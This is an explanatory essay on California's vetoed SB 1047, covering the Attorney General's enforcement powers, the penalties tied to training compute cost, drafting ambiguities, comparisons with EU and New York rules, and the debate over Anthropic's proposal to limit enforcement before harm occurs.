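# Attorney General enforcement and compute-linked civil penalties in California's SB 1047

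## What SB 1047 required and what the Attorney General could ask a court for

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risk from the most expensive AI models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February. Both houses passed it in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, so it never took effect. Three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. In his office's press release, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, Wiener called the bill a "light touch" measure and said it wrote into law what the largest AI companies had already promised to do voluntarily.

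SB 1047 was meant to reduce the risk of catastrophe from "AI models so advanced that they are not yet known to exist", according to *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing that June. The committee was firm that the bill created no licensing regime. Developers did not need the state's permission to train or release a model, but they had to follow rules, keep records and file papers. If a developer broke the rules, the Attorney General, California's chief legal officer, could take it to court. Enforcement therefore depended heavily on section 22606, which listed what the Attorney General could ask a judge for.

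### Models, developers and duties

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in its enrolled text (the final version, which went to the governor), defined a covered model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a cost above $100 million, priced at average market rates for cloud computing. Fine-tuning a covered model, which means adjusting it with more data, could create a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Developers estimated these costs themselves, and their estimates had to be reasonable. From 2027 a state body, the Government Operations Agency, would have reset the operation counts each year. It could not change the dollar figures, which moved only with inflation, so a cheaply trained model could not become a covered one without new legislation. In June 2024 the Assembly committee estimated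 that the most advanced models of the day were at roughly a tenth of the 10^26 threshold.

The developer was whoever did that training or that large-scale fine-tuning. Its duties extended to copies of the model and to some modified versions, which the bill called covered model derivatives.

Those duties aimed at preventing critical harm, a term with four branches:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
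- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it;
- casualties or damage on the same scale from a model acting with limited human oversight, in ways that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did them;
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

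In every case, a covered model or derivative had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count. Harm also did not count unless the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model had caused or materially enabled it. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a plain-language guide to the bill, predicts that judges would treat this last exclusion largely as a "but-for" test, asking whether the malicious actor could have done the same damage anyway.

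Before training began, the developer had to put cybersecurity protections in place and be able to carry out a prompt full shutdown, meaning a halt to training and to every copy of the model under its control. The shutdown duty did not cover copies that other people had downloaded and were running themselves. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol, its plan for managing the risk of critical harm, which had to include testing procedures and the conditions that would trigger a shutdown. Developers were largely free to choose what went into the protocol, but they had to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to check whether they had followed them. They also had to implement the protocol as written, so a company that ignored its own protocol would have been breaking state law.

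Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance, the developer had to assess whether the model could reasonably cause or materially enable a critical harm. The developer also had to record the tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them, and take reasonable care to build in safeguards. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the bill banned release.

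Other duties lasted as long as the model was in use. Every year, the developer had to review its safeguards and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor. It had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as theft of the model's weights (its trained numerical parameters), a critical failure of its controls, or the model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Companies that rented out large computing clusters had separate duties, mostly to identify their biggest customers and find out whether those customers meant to train a covered model.

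### How a civil action by the Attorney General works

In a civil action, one party asks a court for money or for an order against another. Under SB 1047 the party suing is the state, and by the time of the *Section-By-Section Summary* the bill no longer had criminal penalties. Many California statutes work this way. *Civil Code section 1749.8.4*, reprinted on the website Public.Law, is a short example. A violator owes up to $10,000 per violation, which only the Attorney General can recover, in a suit on behalf of the people of the State of California. If the suit succeeds, the Attorney General can also get legal fees and an injunction.

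SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General ask a court for several remedies, which serve quite different purposes. Suppose a developer skips the tests its protocol calls for and releases a model, and a criminal then uses the model to knock out a regional power grid.

A *civil penalty* is money the developer pays to the state for breaking the law, separate from anything the victims receive. *Compensatory damages* are based on the loss, such as the utility's ruined transformers or the hospital's spoiled medicines. *Punitive damages* are added to compensation as punishment. California's general statute on punitive damages requires clear and convincing evidence of oppression, fraud or malice, so carelessness alone would not be enough.

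*Injunctive relief* is a court order to do or stop doing something. The judge might order the developer to withdraw the model, or to run the missing tests before offering it again, and a company that defies such an order risks being held in contempt. *Declaratory relief* is a milder remedy in which the court rules on what the law means for the parties, for instance that the developer's protocol falls short of the statute, but doesn't order anyone to act. An award of *legal fees* makes the developer pay the state's costs for the lawsuit.

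### Section 22606, remedy by remedy

Subdivision (a) of the enrolled text let the Attorney General sue over any violation of the chapter and then listed seven kinds of recovery.

The largest civil penalty the Attorney General could seek under SB 1047 was up to 10 percent of the market price of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30 percent for later ones. It was available only if the violation had caused harm or posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety.

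The bill also set two smaller penalties. A developer that silenced or punished a whistleblower, in a way that also broke the Labor Code, faced the penalty already in that code. Penalties for cluster operators and auditors were capped at $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for a later one, and $10 million in total for related violations. The clause on auditors cites a paragraph about the developer's duty to publish the audit report, but the ban on knowing misstatements by auditors is in the next paragraph. This looks like a numbering error, and it probably would not have mattered much, since another part of the same clause covered auditors who broke the audit rules intentionally or recklessly.

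The fourth item reads, in full, "Injunctive or declaratory relief." It has no amount, date or trigger. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill as it stood in March, lists full shutdown and deletion of the model and its weights among the orders a court could issue. The enrolled text named neither, but its list ended with "any other relief that the court deems appropriate", which gave a judge considerable discretion.

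Monetary damages, punitive damages under the general statute, and attorney's fees and costs came between those two items. The March version provided for damages "to persons aggrieved". The enrolled text dropped those words and did not specify who would receive the money, though the *Section-By-Section Summary* interpreted the purpose as redress for harm caused by violations.

Many suits would have turned on whether the developer had taken *reasonable care*, the ordinary negligence standard: the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. Subdivision (b) gave courts four things to weigh:

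1. the quality of the developer's safety and security protocol;
2. how faithfully the developer implemented and followed it;
3. whether the protocol, on paper and in practice, was worse than, comparable to or better than those of developers of comparably powerful models;
4. the quality and rigor of the developer's work in investigating, documenting, evaluating and managing the risk of critical harm.

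All four factors were "relevant but not conclusive". If protocols were thin across the industry, a court could still find a developer careless even though its own protocol was no thinner than its competitors'. The factors would have been irrelevant in some cases, such as a failure to hire an outside auditor for the year, because the quality of a developer's protocol has no bearing on whether it hired one.

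Subdivision (c) blocked two ways for a developer to avoid liability. First, it voided any clause in a developer's terms of service that made customers waive the developer's liability under the bill or assume that liability as a condition of access. Second, it addressed companies that might train a model inside a subsidiary with almost no assets, so that a judgment against the subsidiary would collect almost nothing. The Senate committee called such maneuvers "shell games". The bill directed courts to look past the corporate structure and hold the affiliated companies jointly and severally liable, which means that the state could collect the whole sum from any one of them. This applied only if the companies had acted purposely and unreasonably to limit or avoid liability and the resulting structure would hinder the recovery of penalties or damages or the grant of an injunction, so a group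 with ordinary subsidiaries faced little risk.

Penalties would have gone into an existing state account, the Public Rights Law Enforcement Special Fund.

Section 22606 named only the Attorney General as a plaintiff. A neighboring section let employees harmed by a breach of the whistleblower rules ask a court for an injunction, and another preserved all rights and remedies under existing law, which include ordinary negligence claims. The Senate committee's analysis cites Civil Code section 1714, which already makes people responsible for injuries they cause by failing to use ordinary care. The March version of the bill also directed a new state office to draft model jury instructions for suits by people injured by a covered model.

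### What the Attorney General would have known

The Attorney General can make little use of a power to sue without knowing what happens inside the company. Much of the paperwork the bill required addressed this problem, whether or not that was its main purpose.

The bill required developers to publish their protocols and audit reports, with redactions only to protect public safety, trade secrets and legally confidential information. They also had to send copies to the Attorney General, who could demand the unredacted versions. The state's public records law would not have applied to the Attorney General's copies, so companies would have had one less reason to resist handing them over. With every developer's protocol on file, a state lawyer could also have made the comparison in the third reasonable-care factor.

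The compliance statements might have been more useful still. The bill required a developer to submit one within 30 days of first releasing a model and every year after that, signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. The signer had to assess what critical harms the model might reasonably cause and the risk that the company's own protocol would not be enough to prevent them. In a later lawsuit, a frank assessment would show that management knew of the danger, while the Attorney General could question the basis for a rosy one.

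Incident reports also went to the Attorney General, and cluster operators had to hand over records of their compliance on request. A developer could not stop employees from taking information to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner if they had reasonable cause to believe it showed a breach of the safety duties or an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Disclosures about such a risk were protected even if the model was too small to be covered and the employer had broken no law. "Employee" included contractors, corporate officers and unpaid advisers who worked on such risks.

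Reading all this material would have taken technical skill. In the March version, a new Frontier Model Division would have reviewed developers' certifications and advised the Attorney General on possible violations. The enrolled text removed the division, so the filings would have gone straight to the Attorney General's office.

### From introduction to veto

The dates and votes below, all from 2024, come from LegiPlex, a legislative tracking service.

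- **7 February:** Wiener introduces the bill.
- **21 May:** The Senate passes it, 32–1.
- **3 July:** The Assembly amends it, after Wiener's promise in June to rework the enforcement scheme with the Assembly Judiciary Committee. This is the July text, to which the AI company Anthropic responded later that month.
- **19 and 22 August:** The Assembly amends it twice more.
- **28 August:** The Assembly passes it, 48–16.
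- **29 August:** The Senate accepts the Assembly's changes, 30–9.
- **9 September:** The bill goes to the governor.
- **29 September:** Newsom vetoes it.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out models by cost and size, which could give the public a false sense of security about smaller but equally dangerous ones. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. None of his reasons concerned the Attorney General's suits or the penalties, and he wrote that severe consequences for bad actors "must be clear and enforceable".

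## The penalty as a percentage of training compute cost

Section 22606(a)(1) of the enrolled text fixed the most that a developer could owe the state. Let C be the cost of the computing power used to train the covered model, priced at average cloud rates at the time of training. Then the maximum was:

- 0.10 × C for a first violation;
- 0.30 × C for each later violation.

These were maximum penalties, and a judge could have awarded far less. The California Legislature gave no guidance on how to set a penalty below the maximum. The four factors it listed for judging reasonable care help determine whether a developer broke the law, not how much it should pay.

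C is the amount of computing used in training multiplied by its average cloud price. For example, a training run that took 50 million chip-hours at an average price of $2 per chip-hour would give a C of $100 million. This is much less than the cost of making a model because it excludes salaries and data. It also excludes the cost of running the model for customers afterwards. Failed experiments and small trial runs probably don't count either, since that computing did not train "the covered model", although lawyers could argue about a run that crashed halfway and resumed from a saved copy.

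The bill also used cloud prices to decide which models it covered, but it calculated the cost slightly differently. For coverage, the developer would have made a reasonable estimate using prices at the *start* of training. The penalty clause referred to prices at the *time* of training and did not mention the developer's estimate, so a court would presumably have determined the cost. If prices fell during a training run of many months, the two figures could have differed.

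The bill set no overall cap on a developer's penalties. A first violation and three later ones could, in principle, have led to penalties of 10 + 30 + 30 + 30 percent, or 100 percent of the training compute cost.

### From development cost to compute cost

The percentages stayed at 10 and 30 from March 2024 to the final bill, but the cost they applied to changed. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, the March version used the cost of developing the model, excluding labor. That would have included data licenses and probably failed experiments. The court would also have had to examine the company's accounts to settle questions such as how much of a data center's cost to assign to one model.

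The version of 5 June 2024 changed the basis of the penalty from the developer's "cost, excluding labor cost, to develop the covered model" to what the computing power would have cost at market cloud prices. One online copy of the California Legislature's June text includes both wordings because it runs the deleted words and their replacements together. *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, a report by the legislation-tracking firm MultiState, describes the amendment as having "clarified" the penalty, which understates the change.

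The Assembly privacy committee's analysis for its hearing on 18 June still gave the old base for the penalty in its summary of the bill. The July text, published as the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), and the enrolled text both have the compute base in the operative clause.

In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed most of the June rewrite, though he thought the new $100 million condition for covering a model severely weakened the bill. He called the new penalty base a good change because it would prevent "Hollywood Accounting", film studios' habit of arranging their books so that successful films appear to lose money. An AI company facing a penalty based on development cost would be tempted to understate that cost. The new base uses market prices, which are much harder for one company to manipulate.

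### What the ceilings come to

If a model's training compute cost $100 million, the penalty would have been capped at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The bill covered a newly trained model only if its training compute cost more than $100 million, so its developer would have faced higher caps than these.

Mowshowitz cites a rough calculation by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of the cost of 10^26 operations, the bill's other threshold. In early 2024, Clark put it at about $70 million, or $110 million on rented A100s, an older Nvidia chip. At $70 million, the run would have fallen below the $100 million threshold, so the bill would not have covered it. The table uses the $110 million estimate, then scales it up tenfold at the same price per operation to represent a much larger model.

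| Training compute, C | Ceiling, first violation | Ceiling, later violation | First-violation ceiling as a share of $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million (the bill's threshold) | $10 million | $30 million | 2% |
| $110 million (10^26 operations on rented A100s) | $11 million | $33 million | 2.2% |
| $1.1 billion (10^27 operations at the same price) | $110 million | $330 million | 22% |
| $5 billion (hypothetical) | $500 million | $1.5 billion | 100% |

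The last column compares the penalty with the $500 million of damage that could count as a critical harm. The ceiling for a first violation reaches that figure only when C is $5 billion, and the ceiling for a later violation only when C is about $1.7 billion. The comparison is a little unfair because the penalty was not meant to pay for the damage, and the Attorney General could seek damages separately.

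How heavy these penalties would be depends on the company's finances. Alphabet, Google's parent, reported revenue of about $350 billion for 2024, so $10 million was roughly fifteen minutes' revenue, and the $330 million in the third row was less than nine hours'. For a start-up that had raised $300 million and spent a third of it on one training run, a $30 million penalty would equal a tenth of all the money it had raised.

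A developer deciding whether to cut a corner would also discount the penalty by the odds of ever paying it:

expected penalty = probability of being penalized × amount

Suppose skipping a set of tests saves $2 million and training compute costs $100 million. If a court would award the maximum penalty of $10 million, skipping the tests loses money on average only when the chance of a penalty is above 20 percent. If the court would award half that amount, the chance has to be above 40 percent.

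For a penalty to be imposed under the enrolled text, the violation had to cause harm or pose an imminent threat to public safety, and the Attorney General then had to find out about it, decide to sue and win. If each of these four steps had a 50 percent chance, the overall chance would be about 6 percent. The expected penalty would then be $625,000 for a first violation and just under $1.9 million for a later one, which is still slightly less than the company saved.

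These odds are hypothetical, and the bill's reporting duties would have improved the state's chances of detecting a violation. An order to withdraw a popular model could also easily have cost a developer more than the penalty. But with these numbers, a 10 percent cap is a fairly weak deterrent by itself, at least for models near the threshold.

### Hard cases

The bill did not define a "subsequent" violation, although classifying a violation that way could triple the maximum penalty. Suppose a developer fails to run its promised tests, releases the model anyway and then does not report a safety incident. The state might call that three violations, two of them subsequent, while the developer would call it one course of conduct. The bill also left unclear whether a court had to rule on one violation before another could count as subsequent, or whether the state could allege both in the same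 lawsuit.

The ceiling is less clear when a developer's violations involve two models. Suppose the first violation involves Model A, whose compute cost C is $100 million, and the second, two years later, involves Model B, whose C is $1 billion. If the count restarts with each model, the ceiling for the second violation is 10 percent of B's cost, or $100 million. If the count follows the developer, the ceiling is 30 percent of B's cost, or $300 million. It could also be $30 million, because the clause sets the higher ceiling at 30 percent of "that value", and the only value it has given by that point is the cost of the model in the first violation. The $300 million reading seems the most natural for a rule aimed at repeat offenders, but the wording is ambiguous.

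The penalty ceilings for a fine-tuned model depend on whether its training compute cost includes the original training. If one company trains a covered model for $200 million and another fine-tunes it for $15 million, using enough operations to create a new covered model, the second company is the developer of the new model. Its penalty ceilings are $1.5 million and $4.5 million if only the fine-tuning counts, or $21.5 million and $64.5 million if the original training counts too.

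A court seems more likely to use the smaller figures. The bill's definition of a developer treated large-scale fine-tuning as a form of "initial training", and *SB 1047* (2024), a guide to the bill by the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, calls models made this way "new models". It would also be odd to base one company's penalty on another's spending. Still, nearly all of the fine-tuned model's abilities might come from the original $200 million of training, and the words "used to train the covered model" could be read to include that cost.

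The bill was meant to keep the original developer responsible for lightly modified copies of its model, but the enrolled definition of those copies included fine-tuned ones only if the fine-tuning cost *more* than $10 million. Read literally, a copy fine-tuned for $50,000 to remove its safeguards would not qualify as a derivative under that clause. This looks like a drafting mistake in which the cost test for new covered models was copied without being reversed. A court might have declined to read the clause literally, because the bill's other provisions often mention unsafe modifications.

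C is based on what the training compute would have cost in the cloud, not on what the developer paid. If the cloud price was $100 million, a company that trained the model on its own chips for $60 million would have a C of $100 million. So would a start-up that paid a $30 million premium for scarce chips to do the same training. This treats companies equally, so owning a data center does not lower the penalty.

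The "average market price" would have been hard to work out. Clark's two figures are for the same number of operations, yet one is more than 50% higher than the other. The court would have had to choose between the price of the chips the developer actually used and an average across all chips on the market. It would also have had to decide whether to count the discounts that large customers negotiate. Chips that a company designs for itself and never rents out have no market price. Expert witnesses could presumably have agreed on a range, but perhaps not a narrow one.

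### Fixed caps for cloud operators and auditors

The July text had no separate penalty scale for companies that rent out computing clusters. It listed their failures to check on customers among the bill's unlawful acts and had a single penalty clause, tied to the cost of training "the covered model". A cloud company that kept poor customer records might therefore have faced a penalty based on the cost of its customer's training run, perhaps $100 million for a model that cost $1 billion to train.

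The enrolled text replaced this with fixed caps of $50,000 and $100,000, which also applied to auditors. Reaching the $10 million limit on related violations would have taken about a hundred of them. The text set no such limit for developers. This would have helped the state in a dispute over how to count violations, because it suggests that the drafters knew how to cap related violations and chose not to do so for developers.

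A $50,000 penalty is trivial for a large cloud company, and a $100,000 penalty is nearly so, but several $100,000 penalties could ruin a small auditing firm.

This clause was carelessly drafted. It cited section 22603(e)(6) for the auditors' rules, almost certainly a mistake for (e)(7), and it applied the $50,000 cap to "a first violation of Section 22604", which deals only with computing clusters. Taken literally, the clause set no cap for an auditor's first violation, though a court would probably have applied the $50,000 figure anyway.

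### Is training compute the right base?

Basing the penalty on training compute cost has some advantages. The maximum penalty is highest for the largest training runs, which worried the bill's supporters most. A developer had to estimate its compute cost to know whether the bill applied, so both sides would have had a rough figure long before any lawsuit. The method also works for a company with no revenue, such as a young laboratory or one that gives its models away.

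The penalty ceiling depends on the cost of training compute, which is a poor guide to how badly a developer behaved. If two models cost the same to train, their developers face the same ceiling, even if one was reckless and the other merely careless, or if one's violation injured one person and the other's killed thousands. A judge could distinguish between them only by setting penalties below the ceiling. The ceiling also doesn't depend on profit. A model that cost $100 million to train might earn billions, but the ceiling would still be $10 million.

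The base also shrinks as computing gets cheaper. Mowshowitz's complaint about the $100 million threshold, which he expected to exempt more and more powerful models as prices fell and training methods improved, applies to the penalty too. The maximum penalty for an existing model would not change, because the clause fixed prices at the time of training, but an equally capable model trained a year later would have a lower maximum. Rising budgets might hide this effect for the biggest models, which Mowshowitz expected to cost far more than $100 million, but the maximum would still fall for a company that only matched the previous year's capabilities at lower prices.

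Industry complained that the penalties were too large. In April 2024 the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) called them excessively harsh and warned that "this sum could amount to many millions". Penalties were then based on development cost excluding labor, but the warning also applied to the later base, under which the maximum penalty for a first violation involving a newly trained covered model was at least $10 million. Whether that is excessive is debatable, since any developer facing it had to be able to put more than $100 million of computing into a single model.

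The Chamber's argument about who should pay was stronger. It said that liability should rest with the user who meant to do harm, and that developers could not foresee every misuse of their models. If that is right, a smaller percentage would not solve the problem, because the penalty would still fall on the wrong party. The change of base in June did not win the Chamber over either. It wrote on behalf of a coalition of trade associations, in a letter quoted in the Assembly committee's June analysis, that the bill still made AI business too risky in California, "particularly given the potential penalties".

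### Fines in the European Union and New York

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, bases its fines on revenue. Article 101 lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the violation in setting the amount. A separate article allows fines of up to 7 percent of turnover or €35 million for banned uses of AI.

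Three percent of Alphabet's 2024 revenue, its maximum fine under the European formula, is about $10.5 billion, roughly a thousand times SB 1047's first-violation ceiling for a model trained with $100 million of compute. The European formula also weakens one of the arguments for basing penalties on compute, because a company with no revenue still faces a fine of up to €15 million, the fixed amount that applies when the percentage comes to less. A compute base is still better at distinguishing between two companies without revenue when one has trained a far bigger model.

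New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, capped penalties at fixed dollar amounts. The version that passed the legislature in June 2025 let the state's Attorney General seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, depending on severity, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). SB 1047 would have set the same ceilings for a model trained with $100 million of compute, an amount the New York bill also used as a threshold for covering newly trained models. The New York bill therefore applied California's minimum ceilings to every developer it covered, however large the model.

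Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, on the condition that the legislature amend it. The agreed amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The amended act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. California's later law, SB 53, caps penalties at $1 million per violation. For a model with $1 billion of training compute, that cap is 0.1 percent of the compute cost, whereas SB 1047 would have allowed 10 percent for a first violation.

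## Pre-harm enforcement and Anthropic's case against it

Pre-harm enforcement is legal action against a developer for breaking the bill's rules before any harm has occurred. It works like a speeding ticket, which a driver has to pay even if nobody got hurt. Liability after harm is like the lawsuit that follows a crash. A licensing system is like requiring drivers to pass a state test and get permission before they drive.

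SB 1047 relied on lawsuits instead of licenses, and much of the debate over the bill in the summer of 2024 was about how early the state could sue.

### What the July text allowed

The online copy of the July text also mixes in deleted wording, so two enforcement sections appear one after the other. The section that begins "The following are unlawful acts" appears to be the one that was not deleted. Unlike the other, it lists unlawful acts and lets the Labor Commissioner sue as well as the Attorney General, which matches the California Legislature's summary at the top of the bill.

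The bill's list of unlawful acts covered any breach of the developer's safety duties, the whistleblower rules, or a requirement, unrelated to safety, to publish a uniform price list for access to its models. For any violation from 1 January 2026 on, the Attorney General could seek the compute-linked penalty, whether or not the model had hurt anyone or was likely to. Read literally, the text allowed a penalty of up to $100 million against a company that had spent $1 billion on training compute and failed to publish a price list, though a judge would have been very unlikely to impose anything close to that amount.

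The July text set a much higher bar for injunctions than for civil penalties. A court could order a developer to modify, shut down or delete a model only if the model had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. The Attorney General could therefore seek millions of dollars in penalties for a poor protocol before any harm occurred, but probably could not get an order requiring the company to fix it. This seems backwards, since the order would be the milder remedy for most companies.

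The July text set a standard for the content of a developer's protocol. The protocol, if followed, had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also had to name specific tests and the results that would be sufficient. The bill defined reasonable assurance only by saying that it did not mean full or practical certainty. A developer could therefore publish a protocol, follow it exactly and still lose in court because the protocol was inadequate.

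The Frontier Model Division, which the enrolled text later removed, would have helped decide what was adequate. It would have advised the Attorney General and issued guidance, standards and best practices, reviewing them every two years. A five-member board, with seats for the AI industry, academia and the open-source community, would have supervised it. Developers only had to "consider" the division's guidance. But the division would also have proposed jury instructions for cases under the bill, including how juries should treat its own regulations, so developers would have been unwise to ignore the division.

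Suppose a developer filed a protocol in 2026 that set aside two days for testing whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. If the division's staff thought two days was far too short, they could tell the Attorney General, who could sue for the penalty immediately, whereas under pure liability the state couldn't sue until an attack had happened.

### The letter of 23 July

Anthropic (2024) set out its objections in a letter to Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Two days later, Axios' *Anthropic weighs in on California AI bill* (2024) first reported the letter. Anthropic would not support the bill as written, but promised to support it if the legislature made all the changes it requested. The company expected models capable of catastrophic harm in the near future and wrote that the private sector lacked adequate incentives to manage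 the risk.

It proposed a framework in three parts:

1. Companies whose models cost more than $100 million to train must write and publish a safety and security protocol, but the state does not prescribe or enforce what is in it.
2. Before any harm, the state enforces only honesty and transparency, by checking that companies publish their protocols and don't misrepresent how well they follow them.
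3. After a catastrophe, a developer shares liability if its protocol fell short of best practices or relevant standards in a way that materially contributed, even if someone else partly brought the catastrophe about.

The detailed amendments went slightly further than the second part. They kept pre-harm enforcement for a failure to develop, publish or implement a protocol, for materially false statements about it, and for imminent, catastrophic risks to public safety. The state could still have sued a company that promised thorough tests and skipped them, because that would have been a failure to implement its protocol. But a company that promised almost nothing would have been fairly safe from a suit until something went badly wrong.

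At that point, the quality of the protocol would have helped determine whether the developer had taken reasonable care. To explain why a developer should answer for other people's crimes, Anthropic contrasted AI with laptops. A laptop maker cannot realistically stop a terrorist from using its machine to plan an attack, but a developer can in principle train a model to refuse. Anthropic therefore argued that developers have a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it.

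Anthropic also wanted to abolish the Frontier Model Division, which would have had little left to do. It wanted to replace deletion of a model's weights with "full securing", in which the developer destroys all but a few heavily guarded copies. It did not ask for lower penalty percentages.

### Who should decide what is safe?

Anthropic's case rests on four premises: best practice is unsettled, the state may prescribe the wrong measures, developers know more than the state, and liability after a catastrophe gives developers enough reason to take precautions. Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), a standard work in law and economics, can be used to test these premises. It compares liability with safety rules on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the party at fault could pay for the harm, whether that party might escape a lawsuit, and what each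 system costs to run.

Anthropic based the first premise on its own experience. Its leaders, including the chief executive, had spent months drafting its protocol, the Responsible Scaling Policy, but the first product launch under it still exposed many ambiguities. A state agency that had never built a frontier model would presumably find writing one harder.

The July text left most of that job to developers, though. *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB-1047 amendments*, a point-by-point commentary on the online forum LessWrong, notes that the bill set requirements for the structure of safety evaluations but didn't dictate their details. Anthropic could fairly answer that this vagueness was the problem, because a developer couldn't know in advance whether it had done enough to avoid a large penalty. But the same objection applies to Anthropic's own plan. After a catastrophe, a court would have to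 decide whether the protocol fell short of best practices, which by Anthropic's account hardly existed yet. The commentary questions whether courts, which have no AI experts on the bench, would judge a protocol better than the division would. A court would at least know what had gone wrong, although hindsight can make a sensible protocol look careless.

The second premise is that the state might get the measures wrong. Anthropic feared that premature rules could lock the industry into poor practices, and that a division with a political agenda could hurt start-ups and independent developers. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), which deals with companies that modify other companies' models, gives a related reason to prefer liability, which is less likely to overregulate because it applies only to risks that have led to harm.

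The simplest objection is that bad guidance would not have stopped anyone from doing good safety work. A developer that thought the division's tests were useless could have run them as well as its own. This would have wasted staff time, perhaps a lot of it, but a company with a nine-figure training budget could probably have spared it.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, shares Anthropic's distrust of a central regulator but also finds liability inadequate while advanced AI is arriving. He proposes private certifiers that the government would authorize and oversee. Companies that chose to meet a certifier's higher standard would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. For those companies, this protection would remove much of the threat of liability that Anthropic's plan depends on.

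Anthropic's third premise, that developers know more, is the strongest. A company sees its own test results and how its model behaves, while the state mostly learns what the company reports. But a company can know about a danger and still not want to spend money on addressing it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) began its June analysis of the bill with an open letter in which current and former OpenAI employees warned that AI companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight".

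Companies may also disagree about the danger. Anthropic presented this as an advantage, writing that honest skeptics could choose not to guard against risks they didn't believe in, "though they do so at their own peril". The AI safety researcher Michael Cohen called the line "jaw-dropping", as the journalist Garrison Lovely reported in *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations*. Anthropic's wording is odd because most of the peril in a catastrophe falls on other people.

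### Is liability enough?

The argument depends most on its fourth premise, which is also its weakest. In theory, a company that must pay for all the harm it causes will take every precaution that is worth its cost. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, identifies two reasons this fails in practice: the company might be unable to pay in full, or it might never be sued.

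A commenter on the LessWrong post illustrates the first with a developer worth $5 billion. If its model causes $1 billion of damage, it can pay, so liability gives it the right incentive. If the damage is $400 billion, it goes bankrupt and the victims bear most of the loss.

Suppose that a precaution would cut the chance of the $400 billion catastrophe by one in a thousand. Its value is then:

- to society: 0.001 × $400 billion = $400 million;
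- to the developer, which can lose only what it has: 0.001 × $5 billion = $5 million.

If the developer also has a 50% chance of escaping liability, the precaution is worth $2.5 million to it. If it also thinks the catastrophe is ten times less likely than it is, the value falls to $250,000. The developer would then refuse to spend $1 million on a precaution worth $400 million to everyone else.

A penalty imposed before harm occurs avoids some of this. If a developer has a 50% chance of paying $10 million for skipping a required precaution, skipping it costs $5 million on average. That can deter a company that doubts a catastrophe will happen, as long as it expects the Attorney General to enforce the law. But the state must also have required the right precaution, which brings back Anthropic's first two premises.

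The problem is less severe for bigger companies because they have more to lose, but $400 billion is more than Alphabet's revenue for 2024. A real safeguard apart from liability is that many people at AI companies would be horrified to cause a catastrophe, whatever the law said.

Another commenter suggested making developers buy insurance for very large losses. An insurer might notice bad safety practices and charge more for them, so the developer would pay for them long before any disaster. But the insurer would have to price the risk accurately and stay solvent after paying claims. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that insurers are excluding more AI risks as losses mount, and treats catastrophic risk separately from the losses that existing policies are expected to cover. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), which looks to nuclear power for precedents,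 covers only catastrophes that are still insurable. It also notes that many scholars recommend strict liability, under which victims don't have to prove carelessness. Anthropic's letter proposed neither compulsory insurance nor strict liability.

Proving causation would also be difficult. A terrorist might combine a model's answers with textbooks, laboratory training and help from friends, and the victims would have to show that a defect in the developer's protocol materially contributed to the harm. In civil cases, they would usually have to show that this was more likely true than not. If three companies' models were equally likely to have supplied the missing step, the chance for each would be one in three, and the victims might be unable to prove their case against any of them. Anthropic's proposal would have stopped a developer from escaping liability just because a criminal was also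 to blame, but the victims would still have had to prove causation.

Paying damages afterward can't undo some harms, such as deaths. Anthropic answers that the threat of lawsuits makes companies take care beforehand, and that the state could still step in when a catastrophe was imminent. But stepping in at that point may be too late. Once thieves have copied a model's weights, no court order will get every copy back. Deterrence also works best when companies can learn from smaller accidents. The commenter with the $5 billion example thought that several $1 billion disasters might make developers careful in time, but not if the $400 billion disaster came first.

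Shavell concludes that neither liability nor regulation is necessarily better, because regulators lack information and liability's incentives are diluted. He finds that using both is generally best. The July text and Anthropic's proposal each combined the two, but Anthropic's had far less regulation. Anthropic's criticisms justify dropping the penalty for missing price lists and perhaps the division's vague mandate. They don't justify making the state wait until people die before it can act on a plainly inadequate protocol, especially as Anthropic thought companies' existing incentives were too weak.

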